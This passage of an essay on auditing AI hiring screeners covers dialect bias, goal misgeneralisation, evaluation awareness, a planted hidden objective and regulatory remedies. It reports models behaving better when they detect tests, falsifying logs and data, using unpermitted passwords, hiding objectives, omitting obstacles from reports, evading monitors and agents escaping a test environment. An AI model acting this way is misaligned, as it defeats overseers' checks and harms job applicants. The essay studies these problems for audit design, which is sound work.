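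Few researchers check whether their test resembles real hiring, which is not easy to do. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses fictional cases in hiring, lending and medical triage, and one practitioner reviewed the cases in each field. The paper states that it has not established whether a disparity on these cases would appear in real ones.

### Judging people by dialect

An audit that changes only names will also miss a model that reacts to how people write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 versions of language models short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

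When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", but they were all negative, such as "lazy", when the models were given only text in African American English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

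Hofmann and colleagues traced part of this contrast to training. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5, but not the earlier GPT-3, on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of associations with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of associations with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, whereas common training datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If auditors look for problems that developers have already trained away, a good result is weak evidence about other problems.

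In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on judgments related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. No court decides cases like this, and the models are now outdated, but the problem remains.

The amount of bias a test finds depends on how the test is set up. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was generally stronger when a model saw both dialects together than when it rated each tweet alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. They then retrained another model to give matching tweets the same scores. This reduced the bias on some traits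 when the model rated tweets singly, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to comparisons. If an employer tested the retrained model on one applicant at a time and then used it to rank applicants against each other, the test would not show whether the rankings were biased.

Most people write their résumés in standard English, so dialect may make little difference to an ordinary screener. Dialect could matter much more if the sales company used the same model for chat interviews or to read applicants' social-media posts.

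### Five years at Barcelona's employment agency

Experiments with invented applicants don't show how much conditions vary in practice. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, using records of about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, run the search on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results.

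Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates varied a lot by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle salary (€15,000 to €24,000) | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| High salary (above €24,000) | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
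| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

Galdón-Clavell concludes that the system would have passed an audit of overall rates. Her evidence does not quite support this, because the overall figures are for hires and the figures in the table are for shortlists. An audit that compared overall shortlisting rates might have found a gap. Still, an auditor who looked only at hires, or only at part-time jobs, would have missed the gap in full-time jobs.

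The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, although the agency recorded no retraining of the software and no deliberate attempt to fix the problem. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy. An audit in 2017 would therefore have overstated the gap in 2022, and one done in 2022 might understate it for a year with fewer applicants.

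This is a problem for the argument from consistency. TalentClue may have treated identical searches identically throughout, but different people were searching for different things, and nobody recorded their search terms. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the software, the staff and the mix of candidates. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience and, in 24% of cases, their gender. The audit is good evidence that results can change without a known change to the software, but it does not show who or what caused the change.

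### The same outputs from different objectives

Nobody knows what the software in any of these cases had learned to look for. This is easier to find out in a video game, where researchers choose the reward and can rearrange the game world afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with CoinRun, the coin-collecting game in which a program learned to run to the end of the level.

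The program, which researchers call an agent, starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. A computer generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin.

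They call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's skills carry over to new conditions, but it gets a low reward because it appears to pursue some objective *R′* other than the intended one, *R*. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path *τ* that the agent takes. Let *p_agt(τ)* be the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and *p_dev(τ)* its probability if the agent is just a mechanism without one. Misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average:

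p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

This definition uses behaviour alone, so it leaves *R′* uncertain. The agent might have learned to move right or to head for a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" fitted better.

Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough for the agent to become skilled, and another objective that goes together with the intended one in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common in real tasks. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour the other objective when it is easier to learn, as moving right probably is compared with recognising a coin. So when a test leaves the odds between the two objectives unchanged, those odds may already have favoured the wrong one.

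Suppose a tester had run the trained agent on 100,000 new levels with the coin at the far right, and it had collected every coin. The tester could correctly say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such levels was below 0.003%. But in *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the coin in only 59.13% of levels when the coin could be anywhere. Even that figure overstates how well the agent seeks the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. The study's baseline was 55.50%, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

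The agent ran to the right in the test just as it had in training, where there was no level in which this was a mistake. It wasn't concealing anything. A system that recognised tests would be a separate problem.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent has learned the wrong thing. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so only the designers could say which they had meant. Similarly, an employer whose best salespeople all had degrees and all lived nearby has not specified which trait a hiring model should select for.

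A single program can also learn more than one thing. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward to expect, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. A court could still treat such a program as a single practice, as Kim and Eisler want, but "flat" is a doubtful description of what it has learned.

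Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Similarly, the sales company could put some of its weaker salespeople's records into the successful template, retrain the screener, and test it on résumés in several layouts. But the researchers knew to move the coin because they had put it at the far right themselves, and nobody at the sales company has any reason yet to suspect the template.

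## Systems that hold a hidden objective or recognise a test

The game-playing agent that ran past the coin would have done so whether or not anyone was watching, so researchers could expose the fault by moving the coin. A fault is harder to find if the system behaves well because someone is testing it. Suppose the sales company now screens applicants with a language model, and an auditor sends the model 3,000 résumés in one afternoon, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. A capable model might recognise this as a test, because no real employer receives applications like these. If it rates men and women equally for that reason, the audit doesn't show how it rates real applicants.

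A traditional screener has little chance of recognising a test, because it receives only a few dozen columns of data. A language model has a better chance, because it reads the whole prompt and test prompts often look artificial.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Statistical sampling assumes that picking a case for the test does not change how the system handles it. That assumption fails if the system can recognise tests, because its outputs then depend partly on whether it is being tested, and every case in the sample is part of a test.

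Write *a* for the share of audit cases that the model recognises as tests, *e₁* for its error rate on those cases, and *e₂* for its error rate on cases it takes to be real. Then:

error rate in the audit = a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₂

In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, its error rate will be close to *e₂*. But 3,000 trials without an error only show that the whole right-hand side is probably below 0.1%. If the model makes no errors when it recognises a test, *e₂* could be as high as 0.1% divided by (1 − *a*):

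| Share of audit cases the model recognises | Highest error rate in unrecognised cases that 3,000 clean trials leave open |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100% |

In the last row, the model treats about three of the 3,000 cases as real, and there is a 5% chance that it recognises all 3,000 as tests. At 99% recognition, an auditor would need 300,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and at 100% no number of trials would be enough.

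These are worst cases, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, but such recognition rates do occur. According to Digital Today, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%. At that rate, 3,000 trials without an error could not rule out an error rate of about 36% in unrecognised cases. OpenAI then built tests that recreate real use, which the model recognised far less often.

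### A model with a planted objective

A system can also have a hidden objective without reacting to tests. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective and had other researchers look for it.

The aim concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and the altered model was supposed to give whatever answers they would overrate. Marks and colleagues trained it in three steps:

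1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to one of these, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.
2. They rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases.
3. They trained it not to reveal this aim when someone asked.

The model also exploited the other five biases, although it had only read about them. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim, because learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it showed the other five.

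Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew that there was something to find but not what it was or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams drew on several kinds of evidence:

- *Training data.* Searching the data for suspicious subjects turned up the invented documents about reward models.
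- *Internal calculations.* A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Some of the components that auditors found suspicious had to do with biases in reward models.
- *Behaviour.* Marks and colleagues had trained the model to keep its secret when answering as an assistant. But a language model can also write the user's half of a conversation, and in that role it gave the secret away.

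The experiment leaves open whether outputs alone can reveal a hidden objective, because only one team worked from outputs alone and it may have been unlucky. The user's half of a conversation is also an output when the model writes it, though commercial chat services don't normally let customers generate it. Outsiders could read the strange recipes too, but they lacked the reason that the training data gave for connecting chocolate in a recipe with oddities in other answers.

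The result is a much bigger problem for audits that compute a fixed statistic. If the sales company had used this model, an auditor could have compared selection rates by sex and race without getting close to discovering the model's hidden objective. The auditor would have noticed a disparity only if the answers that reward models overrate happened to favour one group.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested more systematically how much access helps auditors. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, then trained another program to estimate each gap. More queries and a larger estimating program improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal calculations did. But seeing at least one layer of a model's internal calculations was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models.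 Extra layers sometimes didn't help when the lies were of a kind absent from the detector's training data. The most useful resource for an auditor therefore depends on the question, and someone who only wants to know the gap in selection rates may not need to look inside the system.

Planting the aim made the auditors' work easier than usual. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents that described the aim explicitly, so a good search could find it. By contrast, the sales company has no record describing its screener's preference for a certain résumé template. The teams also knew that the model had a fault, whereas an ordinary auditor has to decide when to stop looking. Because all four teams examined the same altered model, the experiment could not measure how often auditors with the same tools would report a fault in a sound one.

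### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness became news in October 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability more carefully in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked 12 models which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers outscored that company's older ones.

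Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in an ordinary test. Evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, to see whether it considers the possibility of being tested without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports figures from this method, both from OpenAI and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Forkast reports Apollo's earlier results.

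| Model | Test | Samples in which the notes showed awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a pre-release version | Apollo, earlier tests | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo, earlier tests | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, later tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, later tests | 41.1%, or 50.6% with maximum reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks | 9.6% |

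How often models show awareness of being tested depends at least as much on the test as on the model. The rate fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol before rising again. Test awareness also appears in real use. In the original coding sessions that OpenAI replayed, drawn from several models, 0.76% of the notes showed awareness of a test, though none was taking place.

The rise has continued since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card that OpenAI published in November, reports as a headline finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers don't want, although GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score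 means that developers are losing ground. That may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the models simply behaved alike.

A model's notes can also leave out what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, a simple detector could tell test prompts from ordinary ones from the model's internal activity alone. This shows that the information is present inside the models but doesn't show that they use it, and the detector might be responding to little more than the format of the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that benchmarks for evaluation awareness measure only partly related things.

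*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that notices a test may do nothing about it. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure.

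The best way to tell them apart is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes such an experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers deleted a model's remarks about being in a test from its reasoning and let it continue, covert misbehaviour became more common. When they inserted similar remarks into reasoning that had none, it became less common. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely, so the model's belief that it was in a test only partly determined what it did.

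An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from one task. They show that the newer model responds to being told about a test, which is different from noticing one.

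OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, having each model carry on from the same point while another model imitated the software tools. GPT-6 Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as using a password it had no permission to use, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned tests more often, but it still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although awareness they didn't write down still could.

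Apollo was more cautious about its own results. It concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a very large improvement when judged by outputs alone.

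Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked outsiders' software in 60 of 499 runs. In its notes, it often considered that the network might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result exaggerates the danger. The Institute does not yet know whether this is so, and points out that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly declaring them simulated.

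### Whether there is a harmful aim

A model can behave differently in tests without having a harmful objective. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, traces how the company's o3 model came to recognise tests during training. Over one stage of training on difficult tasks, the share of alignment tests that the model explicitly identified as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage included no alignment tests or safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that working out how a task will be scored generally helps a model get a high score, so training rewards it whatever the task is.

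Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one test, the model was under pressure to falsify a log of measurements. Late in that stage of training, it falsified the log in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about oversight in 54.9%. By release, those figures had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. Anyone looking only at the outputs would have recorded a success, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest records for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about who was checking.

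A model can harm job applicants without having a harmful objective. Suppose training has taught a model to be careful with prompts that look like discrimination tests, only because careful answers to them earned high ratings. If the model is less careful with ordinary applications for sales jobs and rates women lower, women lose interviews even though the model has no objective of excluding them.

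### Bias tests in particular

Nobody seems to have published a study devoted to whether models recognise tests for discrimination. Most of the research concerns sabotage, deception and hacking. Li and colleagues used a collection that includes two bias tests, but these account for only 21 of its 413 test transcripts, too few to conclude much about bias tests in general.

The nearest evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values silently affect their answers. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of a test of the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias, which fell in almost every model they tried. The bias was towards things the models favoured, not towards a race or sex, so the result may not apply to hiring. Without the added sentence, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test.

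Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after they added a real company's details to the prompt. This would fit the same pattern if the models had recognised the simpler prompts as tests. But the added details also changed what the models had to consider, which may be the whole explanation. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the realistic prompt and varying only whether it mentions a test.

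Bias tests may be easy for models to recognise, because many use well-known question sets, stock names and pairs of nearly identical résumés, and developers have had years to train models on such material. Recognition may not change the scores, and evidence from other subjects suggests that its effect would vary a lot between models.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. During these laboratory tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software used signs like these to decide when to run the pollution controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

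Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit there, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it.

The comparison with an AI system that recognises tests is close with respect to measurement. In both cases, the results are accurate for test conditions but wrong for everyday use, and someone has to collect evidence from everyday use to discover the difference. For the sales company, that evidence would be the model's ratings of real applicants.

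Volkswagen's engineers couldn't build a diesel engine that met American emissions limits and would also sell, so they wrote software that made the cars meet the limits only during tests. The company pleaded guilty in 2017. Investigators could look for the people who had made the decision, read their messages and establish a motive that explained the software. A company that sells or uses a hiring system could likewise make it behave better in an audit than in use.

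When a model learns its objective in training, there may be nobody who intended to discriminate. Nobody at OpenAI instructed o3 to notice alignment tests, and it developed the habit during training unrelated to them. If the sales company's model treated women fairly only when it recognised an audit, an investigator might read every email at both companies and find that everyone had wanted a fair screener. An American claimant would then be unlikely to prove intent and would have to rely on disparate impact.

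Volkswagen's software was also a separate mechanism that engineers could identify and change. In a language model, whatever distinguishes a test from real use is part of the same weights that produce the rest of its behaviour. Developers can train the model on cases where they caught it misbehaving, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against this kind of reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection instead.

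## What regulators could require besides output tests

In addition to output tests, regulators could require companies to keep testing after release, to justify a system when something looks wrong, to disclose what developers trained it to do, and to let someone examine what it learned. They could also ban building or using a system in order to discriminate. Each requirement would reveal some faults that an ordinary audit misses, but not all of them.

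### Misalignment and bias in one European list

Some of this already exists for the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A screener trained on a few thousand personnel records is far outside its scope, but a language model that the sales company rents may fall within it.

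Developers who sign must look for sources of risk in a model, including its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The list of ten propensities starts with misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, and discriminatory bias is fifth. Later entries include disregard for legal duties and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Both a faulty aim and a bias against some group therefore count as propensities that the developer has to look for.

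In practice, every developer who signs must assess four particular risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control; large cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The entry on loss of control lists misalignment with human intent as a possible cause. The entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics, but discrimination itself appears only among the examples of other risks a developer might count as systemic. A developer could therefore study at length whether its model would resist being shut down, and decide that bias in rating résumés needs no such study.

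The *Code of Practice* also requires evaluators to show that their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test differs from real use. They must reduce the risk that the model deceives them, which by the Code's definition includes recognising a test and underperforming on it. For each relevant test, the developer gives the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so officials can check whether the prompts resemble what real customers would write.

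### Testing in real use

The smallest addition would be to require developers to keep running the output test on real cases after release and to report the results separately for each condition. Under the *Code of Practice*, developers must keep collecting information about how a released model behaves, for example from users' complaints, logs that protect privacy, or reasoning hidden from customers. Normally they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and they may not train on those evaluators' prompts without permission.

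This could expose the sales company's résumé template. Suppose 5% of applicants use the template in January. The screener passes 60% of them and 16% of everyone else, so it passes about 18% overall. In spring, a careers website gives the template to 70% of applicants, and the overall rate jumps to about 47%. If men and women use the template equally often, the impact ratio stays at 1 throughout. But the recruiters now have far too many interviews, and anyone who breaks the results down by résumé layout can trace the increase to the template.

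Real cases also help when a model can recognise tests, because they look less like tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately.

Somebody still has to guess which conditions matter. Recording everything is no answer, because more comparisons produce more false alarms. If the company checks 20 unrelated conditions at the 5% significance level and the screener is fair in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

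1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testing each condition at the 0.25% level brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but the tests will then probably miss a real gap in a small group. Actual outcomes are also slow to arrive, and the company will not know for three years whether this spring's recruits win promotion.

A regulator who relies on a company's figures must also trust that they are accurate. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors needed access to the model's internal calculations to detect this well, and access to the earliest layers helped most.

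The main weakness of monitoring is that it finds faults only after they have affected people. That may be tolerable for a hiring screener if the company checks often and corrects mistakes quickly.

### Requiring a justification

Regulators could also require a developer, once a warning sign appeared, to explain what the system is for and what it predicts, and to show that no safer alternative would serve. Disparate impact law has a similar step, which the four-fifths formula left out, but in American law the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The requirement would move that burden to the developer, who has the data and software to build a rival screener, which a rejected applicant can hardly do.

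No developer can rule out every alternative target, but a regulator could require a comparison of several plausible ones, as the researchers did with the hospital's risk score. Suppose the screener trained on promotions has an impact ratio of 0.60, while one trained on sales figures has a ratio of 0.85 and picks people who sell just as much. The company would then have no good reason to keep training on promotions.

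The *Code of Practice* requires developers to explain in detail, before release, why a model's risks are acceptable, even if there has been no warning sign. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the sales company, the explanation might fail if more than a tenth of applicants used the same résumé template. The company could then monitor how many did, but only if it had thought of that condition. Developers do not have to show that no safer model would do the same job, which was the most demanding part of the legal test.

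Companies may also be able to justify their systems too easily. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports scholars' concern that an employer can defend a system by saying it optimises something the business needs. As more companies rely on AI, it becomes harder to argue that a method without AI would work as well.

The Review suggests that requiring human involvement could help, because someone would then know about the bias. Its example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. If Amazon had used the tool without noticing that it marked women down, the company might have argued that it had no effective alternative. That argument would be much weaker once an employee knew, since the obvious alternative was to adjust the tool. A duty to monitor would therefore make a duty to justify more effective, and companies would gain less from not knowing what their screeners do.

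A bigger problem is that a warning sign limited to disparities between protected groups would never detect the résumé template. A broader list of warning signs could include a sudden change in who gets interviews, a large difference between results in audits and results in actual use, or a score that depends on something with no apparent connection to the job. Companies would complain, with some reason, that almost any screener shows signs like these.

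### Disclosing the specified objective

Developers of a purpose-built screener can disclose its specified objective in one line, such as "promotion within three years, from our records for 2015 to 2022". A regulator who reads it can ask who decided the promotions. Once Article 10 of the AI Act applies, it will require developers to record something similar.

Knowing that a language model was originally trained to predict the next word does not help regulators here, but the *Code of Practice* requires more useful information. The developer must describe the model's training method and data in general terms, and provide a model specification and the system prompt. The specification states the principles that the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and what it should refuse to do. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model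 receives before a user types anything.

This kind of specification records what the designers want, rather than a quantity that the training program maximises, but it still gives investigators a definite standard to compare with the model's behaviour. If it requires the model to judge people only on relevant evidence, a preference for one résumé template violates it, regardless of who uses the template. Discrimination law has no term for that fault, but "misalignment with human intent" describes it quite well.

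Disclosure shows the objective a developer specified, but not what the model learned. The sales company's description of its target would not mention the résumé template, although someone who read the training records closely might notice that all the best sellers had used it. Under the *Code of Practice*, most of the information goes to the AI Office in confidence. Developers publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a rejected applicant would probably learn very little.

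Publishing too much about the tests can also backfire. *AI Safety at the Frontier* includes research in which training on descriptions of evaluations, or of the monitors that read a model's reasoning, led models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks. A regulator who publishes the exact design of a test may therefore help future models pass it. An auditor with access to the training data could at least search it for such descriptions.

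### Examining the learned objective

Outputs, justifications and specifications are indirect evidence of what a model has learned. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams that found the planted aim had access to the model's weights and training data. Researchers have since used a model's internal activity to correct a misleading test result.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers then weakened its awareness of being tested, using a method similar to the one Karvonen and Marks used against bias in hiring. They took a direction *v* that goes with the concept "this is a test" and subtracted some of it from the model's internal activity *h*:

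h′ = h − α · v

The number *α* sets the strength of the edit. With the edit, the rate of misalignment was about 8%. The true rate may have been higher, because the edit removed only part of the awareness. The edit may also have disturbed other things in the model, so the estimate could be off in either direction. Even so, the original result alone would have badly misled a regulator.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed that the model was aware of being tested, though it had not said so.

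Such tools are becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read a model's outputs and notes may catch less. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how a neural network works, but that proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its production models by translating their internal activity, but the team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

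A regulator could require an examination of a model's internal activity for signs that the model is aware of being tested. Finding such signs is good evidence of awareness, but finding none should not count as a pass, because the tool may have missed them.

Developers can combine several weak kinds of evidence in a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, in eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The four arguments for this claim draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, the current models' training, and tests of those models.

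The benefit of having four arguments instead of one depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each had a one-in-five chance of missing such a fault. All four would miss it in one case in 625 (0.2⁴ = 0.0016) if they failed independently, but in one case in five if they always failed together. Evaluation awareness could cause a shared failure, at least among the arguments that rely on tests of current and earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

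METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

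That verdict is more useful than a pass or a fail because it shows what the conclusion depends on. If the risk is low only because the model's capability is low, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine a model themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing.

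Outsiders rarely get the access needed for a thorough examination. The *Code of Practice* says that evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to a model's internal activity, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and suggests that at least 20 working days is usually suitable. OpenAI's agents once escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

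### Testing human intent

A regulator can also look for discriminatory intent in people. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent.

The words "by itself" mean that a disparity could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email in which the warehouse owner says the lifting test will keep women out. This is close to the evidentiary reading of disparate impact. The Texas rule is most useful against an employer like the warehouse owner, whose only fault is the reason for buying the test.

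A disparity of any size does not violate an intent rule if nobody intended to discriminate. The sales company's managers did not choose promotion in order to exclude women, and no one chose the template.

The table compares how the five requirements would address faults from earlier examples. The last column covers a language model that treats women fairly only when it detects an audit.

| Requirement | Lifting test bought to exclude women | Unfair promotions as the target | Preference for a résumé template | Fair only in audits |
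|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in real use, by condition | Shows the disparity, not the reason | Only with results other than promotions | Yes, if someone records the layout | Yes |
| Justification after a warning sign | Probably not, as the job requires lifting | Yes, if women are selected less often | Only if the warning signs go beyond disparities | Only if data from real use raise the alarm |
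| Disclosure of target and training data | No | Yes | Perhaps, if a reader spots the template | Unlikely |
| Examination of what the system learned | No | No, as it learned what developers specified | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Ban on discriminatory intent | Yes, with proof | No | No | No, unless someone arranged it |

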